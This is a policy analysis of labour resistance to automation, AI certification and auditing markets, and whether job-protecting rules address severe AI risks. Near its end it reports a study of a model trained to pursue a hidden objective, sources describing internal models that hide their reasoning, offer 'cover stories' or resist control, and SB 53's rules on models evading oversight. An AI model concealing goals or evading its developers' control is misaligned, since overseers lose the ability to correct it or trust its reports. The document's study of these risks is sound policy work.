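The union's legal case is mainly about procedure. The Teamsters (2026) object that the DMV used a shortcut meant for rules with an economic impact of less than $50 million in the first year, and that it claimed driverless trucks would not eliminate any jobs. The union claims in its suit that the jobs of about 200,000 employed drivers and a similar number of self-employed ones are at risk (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*).

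The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) concedes that the complaint about procedure may have merit, but argues that a union that wanted the missing study would ask for it, and that the talk of safety conceals an argument about jobs. The request for a full repeal does suggest that the union would prefer the ban, although courts sometimes strike down rules that an agency adopted improperly. The charge of concealment is unfair, because the Teamsters' own press release calls self-driving trucks "an existential threat to the livelihoods" of members.

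The outcome of the dispute may depend more on politics than on the court. During the 2026 campaign for governor, Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the truck rules if elected. DiFeliciantonio (2026) writes in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* that the next governor will have to balance labour's concerns against a priority of the tech industry.

### Driverless taxis in Massachusetts and Minneapolis

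The Massachusetts governor's office planned to legalise driverless taxis through a provision in an economic development bill, but dropped the provision in spring 2026 after the state's economic development secretary met labour leaders. Some of them were from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers. Wilkins (2026) reports this in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the Boston Globe. The secretary confirmed only that the state had listened to labour, among others, so the union's influence is likely but not certain.

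Massachusetts voters gave app drivers the right to organise in November 2024, and about 18 months later their new union was apparently strong enough to get a line removed from a governor's bill. This is an unusually fast example of policy feedback, in which a policy strengthens a group that then influences later policy. The drivers had the same interest in stopping Waymo before 2024, but they had no organisation to act on it.

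In February 2026, New York's governor withdrew a proposal that would have allowed driverless vehicles outside New York City, according to Rogelberg's *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (2026).

On 9 September 2026, four Minneapolis council members proposed that every driverless taxi carry a licensed driver in the driver's seat, paid at least the minimum wage, from October 2027. They cited both traffic safety and the incomes of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers (Timar-Wilcox, *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars*, 2026). The council passed the ordinance on 1 October. Mayor Jacob Frey's spokesperson had already called it "a back door ban" (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026), and Frey vetoed it.

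Supporters of Minneapolis's autonomous rideshare rules needed nine council votes to override the mayor's veto on 15 October and got seven. They say they will try again, and the neighbouring city of St Paul has ordered its own study, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Waymo is still testing in Minneapolis with people behind the wheel and does not yet carry passengers there.

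Frey's description seems accurate. A driverless taxi's main financial advantage is that it has no driver to pay. If the company still has to pay someone to sit in the driver's seat, it saves almost nothing after buying an expensive car. In Comin and Hobijn's terms, the rule would make a much better technology only slightly better than the one it replaces, at least for the company, and a lobby can hold back a technology with such a small advantage.

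| Dispute | Stated safety reasons | Stated job reasons | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California trucks | Trucks up to 16 times heavier than robotaxis, at high speed, still under test | About 400,000 drivers' livelihoods | Rules in force; lawsuit filed |
| Massachusetts taxis | A person should be able to intervene (the Teamsters, on a separate bill) | Drivers' incomes | No legalisation |
| New York taxis | Bad weather, road hazards and disrupted traffic | Fewer trips for human drivers | Proposal withdrawn |
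| Minneapolis taxis | Traffic safety | Thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers' incomes | Veto stands |

In most of these disputes, the arguments about jobs are more specific than the arguments about safety. In Minneapolis, the reported requirements for the monitor were a driving licence, access to the controls and a minimum wage. A council concerned mainly with safety might also have asked for training, limits on shift length, and a record of each time the monitor had to take over. The record would be the most useful of these because it would show whether the monitor was still needed.

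### What a year's delay costs in crashes

Other places have allowed driverless taxis for years. Waymo had about 4,000 driverless vehicles in 15 cities by September 2026, up from 700 in early 2025, according to Rogelberg. He also cites a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found the vehicles crash less often than cars with human drivers.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road. The study covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo vehicles drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. Waymo vehicles had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 99 percent. They had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with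 other vehicles at intersections. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo.

The interval for serious injuries is wide because Waymo's cars were in only two such crashes. An earlier paper by the same team, covering 7.1 million miles, gives overall rates for crashes with any reported injury. The table converts both papers' figures to rates per 100 million miles and counts each vehicle involved in a crash, whoever was at fault.

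| Vehicles in crashes per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury (7.1 million miles) | 280 | 60 | 220 |
| Suspected serious injury or death (56.7 million miles) | 23 | 4 | 19 |

If a rule kept Waymo out for a year and people drove the 100 million miles it would have driven, about 220 more vehicles would be in injury crashes. About 19 of them (confidence interval 9 to 23) would be in crashes with a serious injury or death. A fleet in one city would drive far fewer miles. 300 cars in Minneapolis driving 50,000 miles each would cover 15 million miles a year. Delaying that fleet by a year would put about 33 more vehicles in injury crashes, about three of them in crashes with a serious injury or death.

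Robotaxis may also add traffic by drawing people off buses or driving empty between trips. If 100 million Waymo miles replaced only 50 million human miles, they would prevent about 8 serious crashes instead of 19. They would prevent none if they replaced less than about a sixth as many human miles.

The delay would make roads safer only if Waymo's rate of serious crashes in Minneapolis were more than six times the rate in the study, assuming each Waymo mile replaced a human-driven one. The four cities in the study see almost no snow, so nobody can rule out a rate that high, but testing through the winter with a safety driver is a good way to find out.

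The comparison has other weaknesses. All the researchers worked for Waymo, though they took the crash data from reports that companies must file with the federal government. The data came from ordinary streets, and Waymo has since started to carry passengers on freeways. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober Uber driver in a recent model may be safer than the average suggests. The 56.7 million miles were also too few to compare deaths, because American driving results in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

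Crash rates also leave out some problems. In December 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco when a power cut put out the traffic lights. The next month, one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Petrow-Cohen reports in *California's Teamsters call for Waymo ban* that the Teamsters then asked California to suspend the company's licence indefinitely. A regulator should investigate a crash like that, but a single crash can't show whether a human driver would have done better.

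These figures don't compare driverless taxis with taxis that have a monitor on board. A monitor might prevent some of the few crashes that remain, or might stop paying attention, as the safety driver in Uber's 2018 crash did. But if the rule simply keeps Waymo away, the relevant comparison is with human drivers, and on current evidence the rule would cause more injuries than it prevents.

### Why the taxi figures don't apply to heavy trucks

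Waymo's safety record doesn't show whether driverless trucks are safe, because the truck developers Aurora and Kodiak built different systems for a different job. The Teamsters are therefore wrong to cite Waymo's accidents against driverless trucks, and a truck company would be wrong to cite Waymo's good record in their favour.

A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 16 times as much as a robotaxi. At the same speed it has 16 times the kinetic energy, and at twice the speed 64 times. It also takes much longer to stop, so its sensors have to identify hazards from further away. Waymo's biggest advantage in the study came at city intersections, which trucks on interstates rarely meet. Unlike most car drivers, truck drivers need a commercial licence, take drug tests and have legal limits on their hours.

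California's million-mile test requirement also won't settle whether driverless trucks are as safe as human-driven ones. Large trucks in the United States are in roughly 0.4 injury crashes per million miles. If a company drove all of its test miles without an injury crash, that would rule out only rates above about 3 per million, more than seven times the human rate. A safety driver would also have been present for half of those miles. Human-driven trucks have a little under 2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so showing that driverless trucks do no worse would take more than 150 million miles without a fatal crash.

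The union's safety argument is much stronger for trucks than for taxis, although its members' jobs are at stake in both. That argument supports a slow introduction with public reporting of crashes, but not a ban on testing with a driver in the cab, because companies would collect the first part of the evidence from those tests.

### A port contract that forbids full automation

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, opposes automation through its contract instead of through legislation. In June 2024 it broke off talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, had let trucks through an automated gate without union labour. Its members went on strike on 1 October and returned after three days with a promised pay rise of about 62 percent over six years. The two sides did not agree on automation until January 2025.

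The contract runs to 30 September 2030 and bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which work without human interaction. The 2018 contract had the same ban. Employers may bring in semi-automated equipment, such as cranes that stack containers by themselves while a person handles the final stage remotely, but they must first agree on staffing with the union. According to press reports, they must also add jobs when they add such cranes.

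The union campaigned mainly on jobs, so there is little safety evidence to weigh. The ban may cost employers less than it seems, which may be part of why they accepted it twice. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Meanwhile, terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have automated much of their yard work under a 2008 contract with the West Coast union, which gave up many of its work rules in exchange for money in 1960.

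### What opponents usually get

Opponents delayed automation in most of these cases. The firemen held off the railways for years, rules for trucks in California took about five years, and drivers in Massachusetts and New York have so far won a delay of less than a year. Supporters of monitors in Minneapolis have not yet delayed anything, because Waymo had no launch date there.

Employers tend to pay workers to accept automation when they can't wait or go elsewhere. Railways can't move their track and ports can't move their harbours, so both had to pay for their workers' agreement. App drivers have much less bargaining power, because Waymo doesn't employ them and a strike by Uber drivers would send Waymo more customers.

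Self-driving truck companies went to other states. California's old ban kept Aurora and Kodiak from testing there for years, and the industry's trade association sees the South as one of the best regions for expansion because of its state rules, according to Trucking Dive. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one, though no law or union required it. California may not see its first commercial driverless trucks until late 2027 at the earliest. A company with ten trucks, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would need a year just to complete the required tests.

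When a technology moves to another state, that state's drivers face the competition first and its other road users bear the early risk. California gets the results without taking part, if the other state collects them. There are still no federal rules for driverless trucks (Jenkins, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*), so what the public learns depends largely on the information each state asks for.

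Permanent prohibition seems to be rare, but these cases may be misleading because some of the disputes are only months old. The clearest example of a long ban is the one on self-service petrol, which New Jersey introduced in 1949, officially because of the fire risk, and Oregon adopted in 1951. Oregon didn't fully lift its ban until 2023, decades after drivers in nearly every other state began filling their own tanks without any obvious wave of fires. Each customer lost only a little time or money, so few people had a reason to campaign against the rule.

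That fits Comin and Hobijn's prediction that barriers hold best against small improvements. It also suggests that Minneapolis's monitors, if the council ever gets them, would be hard to keep for 70 years. A taxi company would have to pay a full wage for every hour a car is on the road, and people in Minneapolis could see the same cars running without monitors in other cities.

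## Certifiers and auditors: what they gain from AI rules and how well they check

California will let a truck run without a driver once its developer has submitted a structured argument that it is safe, which a state agency judges. In many other industries, private companies make this kind of judgment, and the businesses they judge pay them. Certifiers and auditors can therefore gain when automation replaces drivers and reviewers, provided the law requires a certificate. The public also gains only if certifiers are willing to refuse certificates.

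### Who chooses, who pays and who checks

For medical implants, for example, European standards bodies write the technical standards, usually at the European Commission's request. The manufacturer picks a certifier, which EU law calls a notified body, from those that national authorities have approved, and pays its fee. The authorities check that the certifier has competent staff and follows its procedures, but they seldom repeat its tests.

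When customers can choose their certifier, strict certifiers lose business, so they have a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. The economist Thomas Hubbard found in 2002 that Californian drivers were about 30 percent more likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett and colleagues found that emissions-testing stations in New York State were more lenient when they had more competitors nearby.

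Company auditors face the same pressure, and in the United States a public board inspects a sample of their audits. In about 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023, the board found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks risky audits, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion. Even so, that is a poor result for auditors who know their work may be inspected.

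### The market for checking AI

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that the EU adopted that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The delay was partly because countries had been slow to approve certifiers, according to a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing (2026).

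The Act creates limited work for certifiers because it does not require them to check every high-risk system. Among the listed high-risk uses, they currently have a role only in biometric systems, such as facial recognition. A company that sells hiring software, for example, assesses its own product. For regulated products, the amending law states that adding AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to hire a certifier. The manufacturer can still follow official standards instead if the law on that product allows it and official standards or specifications also cover all of the AI requirements.

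Most of those standards don't exist yet. The two standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one AI standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Outsiders can't easily see who is writing the rest. The Commission told a complainant that the committee shares its minutes and list of participants only with those taking part. The European Ombudsman took up the case and found no maladministration, but in November 2026 asked the Commission to make sure the process becomes more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

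Britain has no comparable law, but its government treats AI assurance as a growth industry. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 UK firms that sell it. They employ more than 12,000 people and contribute about £1 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 specialise in AI assurance, and the others include consultancies and technology companies that offer it alongside other services. The department thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. The prospect of this growth gives the government its own reason to favour rules that require assurance.

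To carry out a voluntary accord with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also promised to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before it has standards to audit against.

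| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI in regulated products that need a certifier | European standards bodies | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | National authorities |
| EU, certain systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises | European standards bodies | The Commission | The developer | The Commission |
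| US accord | Apparently each company | Each company | Each company | Nobody named |

The accord is weaker than both EU arrangements in two ways: each company apparently writes its own standard, and the commitments name nobody to check the auditors. It still has some value, since an auditor with good access may find problems the company wants to fix. But nothing in the published commitments would stop a company from replacing an auditor who finds too many problems.

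### What certifiers asked the EU for

Certifiers' responses to the EU's revision of the AI Act show what they want when their own business is at stake. BSI (2026), a large British certifier, published recommendations on the Commission's proposal. The TIC Council (2025), which represents about 100 testing, inspection and certification companies, singled out the plan to stop registering systems that developers themselves classify as not high-risk.

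| Request | Final law |
|---|---|
| Let certifiers examine the data used to train and test AI in regulated products | Restored |
| Fix the start dates instead of tying them to the arrival of standards | Fixed dates |
| Give certifiers a firm role in assessing systems built on general-purpose models, where the proposal said the AI Office "may entrust" them with it | The Commission "shall entrust" the work to certifiers |
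| Keep all the listed product laws under the Act's main rules | Kept, except for machinery |
| Be flexible about when existing certifiers must apply for approval under the Act | A fixed deadline of 28 January 2028 |
| Keep the register (TIC Council) | Kept, with less to fill in |

Certifiers got most of what they asked for. This doesn't prove that they changed the law, because legislators and consumer groups had reasons to want some of the same things.

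Most of these requests would also make AI safer. A certifier who can't look at the training data may miss that a diagnostic tool learned from very few older patients. But each request, including the one about dates, also protects or adds to certifiers' work. BSI argued that delaying the rules leaves people exposed to risky systems and discourages certifiers from investing. If the rules had started before the standards were ready, though, many manufacturers could not have used the standards to avoid hiring a certifier.

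Other certifiers are more open about their commercial interest. Two associations of medical certifiers wanted simplification to strengthen the "sustainability" of the notified-body system, according to IPN's *TEAM-NB & NBCG-Med*. The Swiss certifier SGS, in *EU unveils AI omnibus* (2026), tells clients not to wait for the postponed deadlines and offers them AI readiness assessments. EU law bars notified bodies from consultancy that would compromise their independence, since a firm that helps design a client's compliance will be reluctant to fail that client.

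### A person in the loop or a certificate

None of BSI's recommendations would require a person to approve an AI's decisions, which certifiers would probably request if they wanted to keep AI from acting alone. TÜV-Verband, the German inspection companies' association, says in *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), listed in the German parliament's lobbying register, that it wants a high level of protection that builds on independent testing. TÜV Rheinland requests clear rules for assessing general-purpose AI in *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). These are requests for more certification, which even a fully autonomous system can receive.

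Certifiers defend human oversight when it is one of the things they would check. TÜV AI.Lab (2026), a joint venture of German certifiers, examined 12 EU product laws that some politicians wanted to rely on instead of the AI Act. It found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of them and only partial ones in the law on machinery. It warned that moving these products out of the Act would remove requirements on data, transparency, risk management and human oversight. Human oversight is one of four items on that list, and the Act mostly requires developers to make oversight possible, which allows for a human on the loop.

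The industry's views on automating its own work are more revealing, because there machines might replace its members. The TIC Council's *Quality Infrastructure Framework for the Digitalised World* (2026) calls the human in the loop a core principle. But its definition covers "human approval, input or supervision" at set points, so someone watching a dashboard could count as the human in the loop. The council complains that regulators rely too much on "human-only validation" and wants more automation for low-risk, repeatable tasks. It calls fully automated certification decisions "not acceptable" at present, but wants to leave room for them later. It also wants a say in where partial automation ends and full automation begins.

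Certifiers appear to want to sell more certificates, with fewer hours of labour in each, while still issuing them under their own names. They therefore seem content with autonomous AI as long as they certify it, and the assumption that they want AI kept non-autonomous seems mostly wrong.

Certifiers have not yet had to choose between certification and human review, because EU law tends to add one to the other. For example, two people must normally confirm a match from a remote facial recognition system before anyone acts on it, and the system may also need a certifier's approval. Certifiers have no reason to object to the two-person check. A bill that waived human review for certified systems would be a better test of which they favor.

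### What happened when the polluter stopped choosing the auditor

The best evidence on paid checking comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly emissions audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment they ran with the state regulator.

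They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected 233 for a new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not reward or punish them.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the technicians' earned more.

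The other 240 plants carried on as before. Their auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests they were writing down numbers that would pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was above the limit. Some firms audited plants under both the old and new systems, and the same firm reported more honestly when the plant wasn't its customer. So the false readings came from the old arrangement, not a lack of skill. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

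The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A regulator who copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller benefit. The EU's new arrangement for systems the AI Office supervises copies about half of the experiment's design. The Commission chooses the certifier, but the developer pays the certifier directly, and the law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the tests.

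Repeating a test is also harder for AI than for chimney smoke. A technician can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later, but two competent auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a model is safe. One substitute is to plant a flaw in a model and see which auditors find it. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the goal. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. A regulator could test auditors this way before approving them. The result also suggests that an auditor's access may matter as much as independence, and the published US commitments don't say how much access auditors will get.

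### The implants that passed every visit

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to about 300,000 women around the world. From 2001 it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system since 1997, and its inspectors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. They announced each visit in advance, and PIP staff hid the evidence before they arrived. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they investigated reports that an unusual number of the implants were rupturing. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison.

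Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was to blame. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the product or examine business records, but had to act if it saw signs that something was wrong. Germany's federal court then rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland. The same year a French court ordered the company to pay €60 million to 20,000 women, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris also found it negligent. TÜV Rheinland has always said that PIP deceived it too.

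No evidence has emerged that TÜV Rheinland overlooked the fraud to keep a client. It seems to have done roughly what the rules required, but a determined fraudster could prepare for most of the required checks. The EU has since made medical device certifiers visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

Liability is the usual answer to a certifier's temptation to be lenient, but the damages may have to be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that a client pays €50,000 a year and would stay for ten years if it passed, so failing it costs the certifier €500,000. If a wrongly issued certificate has a 1 percent chance of leading to a successful lawsuit, the certifier loses money by being lenient only if the damages exceed €50 million. The French award of 2017 was about that size. At a 0.1 percent chance, the damages would have to exceed €500 million, which could bankrupt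 many certifiers, and a company can't pay more than it has. Gujarat's reform avoided the need for such large penalties by ensuring that auditors couldn't lose a client by failing it.

### Texas abolishes its vehicle inspections

For decades, Texans had to have their cars inspected every year. The driver chose a private station, which kept $7 of the fee and often sold repairs when a car failed. A bill to end the inspections passed the state senate in 2017 but did not pass the house. The stations' trade association argued that inspections catch worn tyres and bad brakes, and that repeal would hurt thousands of small businesses. Researchers at the University of Texas studied the programme for the state and recommended keeping it, because crashes involving a defective vehicle were more often fatal.

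Evidence that vehicle defects are dangerous does not show that inspections prevent crashes. Fosser (1992) reported a Norwegian experiment from the 1980s that randomly assigned 204,000 cars to an inspection every year for three years, one inspection in that time, or none. The inspected cars were in better condition, but their accident rates were no lower. *It's No Accident* (Hoagland and Woolley, 2018) found no significant rise in crashes caused by mechanical failure after New Jersey dropped its safety inspections in 2010.

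One reason may be that few crashes have a mechanical cause. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, put the share at 2 to 7 percent in 2015. If inspections prevented a third of those, total crashes would fall by about 1 or 2 percent, a change that most studies would miss.

A 1 percent reduction in deaths could still be worth paying for. More than 4,000 people a year die on Texas roads, so it would save about 40 lives. If each of some 20 million inspections cost $7 plus $10 worth of the driver's time, the total would be $340 million, or $8.5 million per life saved. That is less than the roughly $13 million at which the federal transport department values a life. The evidence suggests that the true effect is smaller than 1 percent, but doesn't rule out a reduction that large. The stations could have made a much better case if they had helped someone measure the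 effect during the previous 30 years.

Texas ended safety inspections for most private vehicles on 1 January 2025, though cars in the largest urban counties still need emissions tests. The inspectors were organised and had a plausible safety argument, but they lost. The legislature did, however, keep the $7.50 that the state had been collecting on each inspection, renaming it an "inspection program replacement fee".

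### Competing private regulators

Some writers want private bodies to do more than check against someone else's standard. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that a government decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and Hadfield and Clark expect them to keep up with the technology better than a government agency can.

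They recognise that regulators might also compete by going easy on their clients. They propose that the government measure each regulator's results and withdraw the licence of any that falls short. This could work well for driverless taxis, where crashes are frequent enough to measure. It works badly for very rare harms, because a lax regulator and a strict one would both report none for years.

Ball opposes a single national AI regulator because he thinks it would be an easy target for lobbying. He proposes a voluntary system in which a developer that meets a licensed private body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over what customers do with its models. If the government found that the body had ignored violations, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose the protection. Developers would therefore have reason to avoid a body with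 a lenient reputation, or at least to press it to be strict with its other clients.

Revoking a certifier's authority would punish careful developers along with careless ones, and the government might hesitate to do it to a body that certifies half the industry. Something similar happened in auditing. After Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002, only four firms were large enough to audit the biggest companies. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade taxes, prosecutors settled for a $456 million fine and supervision. Observers widely attributed the settlement to fear of leaving only three such firms.

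Both proposals let the AI company choose its regulator, the feature that Gujarat removed. Hadfield and Clark would object that random assignment removes the reason to develop better methods, since a good regulator would get no more business than a bad one. A government could keep some of that incentive by basing each regulator's share of the work on its record at finding planted flaws. Private regulators would then compete to impress the government instead of their clients, and they would have a reason to lobby over how the government plants the flaws.

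## Whether rules that protect jobs reach the most severe AI risks

The rules requiring human involvement that unions and professions defend mostly apply where a machine's work reaches somebody outside the company, such as a patient, a passenger or a defendant. AI safety researchers worry most about dangers that can arise much earlier. An AI system might escape its developer's control, or help somebody build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It might also let a small group take power without needing many other people to cooperate.

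Any of this can happen without a developer releasing a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They also said that the advances behind these models have made models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

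Mills's sources describe rapid advances in AI research, among other fields, and developers may hand more of this research to their own agents. States don't license AI researchers, so no profession can object that an agent is practising without a licence.

### One rule of each kind

The table shows whether one rule of each main kind would apply to an AI system that does research only inside its developer's company.

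| Kind of rule | Example | Whom it binds | Applies to the internal system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational licence | California's limits on lawyers' use of AI | Lawyers | Only to the company's legal work |
| Required presence | Two-person freight crews | Railways | No |
| Simple human review | Virginia's criminal justice law | Courts, prosecutors and parole officials | No |
| Power to override | California's SB 1011 (not passed) | Electric and gas utilities | No |
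| Independent human evaluation | California's SB 947 | Employers in California | Only if it helps to discipline or dismiss staff |
| Reserved tasks | Texas's SB 815 | Agents who review medical claims | No |

SB 947 comes closest to reaching the most severe AI risks because it binds Anthropic and OpenAI as employers. It might require a person to corroborate software's recommendation to dismiss a researcher, but it would require nothing if the same software redesigned its own successor overnight.

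Supporters can't count these rules as protection against the gravest AI risks, though it would be unfair to call that a defect, since the rules were written for other purposes. The best case for them concerns concentrated power. Virginia's law keeps officials involved in decisions about people's liberty, and those officials could refuse an order. This matters if institutions answer to people partly because they need people's work. A developer that replaces its researchers with AI agents also loses people who could refuse, but none of the six rules would require it to keep them.

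### A law that covers internal use

California's SB 53 applies to models that a developer uses only internally, and it does not protect any occupation. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cal OES (2025), the state's emergency services office. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the law's main terms.

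The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
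- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks, including the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

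The definition omits concentrated power and excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The law sets no safety standard that developers must meet. To win over opponents, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a company that learns to build equally dangerous models with less computing power could escape it. State officials must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

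One worker protection in SB 53 does bear directly on severe risks. Employees who assess or manage these risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, and the developer may not retaliate. The law doesn't require their approval for anything or guarantee that their jobs will continue to exist. It protects people like Mills's sources, who fear that executives will put profits before safety, if they work on these risks and report to the right people. Late amendments removed contractors, so outside testers don't have the same protection.

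### Who can override AI on the power grid

Running power and gas networks is among the union-defended jobs closest to a severe risk, because a mistake or an attack there could cut off hospitals or start a wildfire. In February 2026 Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 1011, sponsored by the state labour federation and five other unions. The original bill would have required a person to approve every output of a "high-risk" automated system, and a licensed engineer to approve engineering decisions. It would also have required utilities to try alternatives before laying off certain engineering and technical staff.

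That version could have made the grid more dangerous. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) warned that the version's definition covered automatic reclosers, which cut the power when they detect a fault and restore it if the fault clears. The definition also covered valves that shut off gas in an earthquake. These devices are useful because they act before a person could approve the action.

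Amendments in April limited the bill to AI models and tried to make human review effective. Reviewers would have needed relevant expertise, enough time and information, and "unimpeded authority" to reject, modify or defer what the AI proposed. The bill would also have barred utilities from using performance targets that made rejection impractical. These conditions closely match what helps human reviewers in experiments.

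Khan's survey, published in August, lists the override power as part of the bill. But the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) shows that the amendments of 18 May removed it, along with the other conditions. The amended bill directed the state's utilities commission to write its own requirements for human review by 2028. Utilities still had to employ enough staff for "meaningful" review, but the bill no longer gave reviewers the power to override, as critics of nominal review would have feared. The commission could have restored that power in its standards. The text doesn't show who asked for the removal.

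McNerney moved the bill to the inactive file on 28 May, before the full Senate had voted on it (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026). A broader bill on human oversight of all critical infrastructure, SB 833, had stalled in an Assembly committee the previous August (LegiScan, *CA SB833*, 2025).

Even the April version would have dealt with only part of the danger. It governed AI that a utility chooses to use, and an attacker who breaks into the control system wouldn't need an operator's approval. Experienced operators could still help to restore the network by hand, though the bill didn't require them to practise. Operators with the power to override a utility's own AI could also stop it from doing something dangerous, but only after recognising the danger. That may get harder because, according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or offer a "cover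 story".

The commission's power to ban a model, which the amendments left in place, might have done more against a severe risk than case-by-case approval, because it wouldn't have depended on an operator noticing the one bad instruction.

### Support in one direction

Even if the rules unions seek hardly touch the worst risks, unions might still help by supporting rules proposed by others. The California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and a council of iron workers' unions all registered support for SB 53, which was sponsored by Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Dozens of other groups also registered support, many of them concerned with AI safety.

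Labour seems to have received a modest reward for supporting the law, whose main provisions don't protect union members' jobs. Union representatives get three of the 14 seats on a body that will plan a public computing cluster, and the body must consider in its plan how to prioritise jobs for existing public employees.

The safety groups did not support SB 1011 in return. Apart from the bill's union sponsors, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) lists only an alliance of retired people and a privacy group as supporters. No professional association of doctors, nurses, lawyers or engineers appears among SB 53's supporters, and the state board that licenses engineers opposed SB 1011. The analysis gives no reason for the board's opposition, but by then the bill had dropped its requirement for a licensed engineer.

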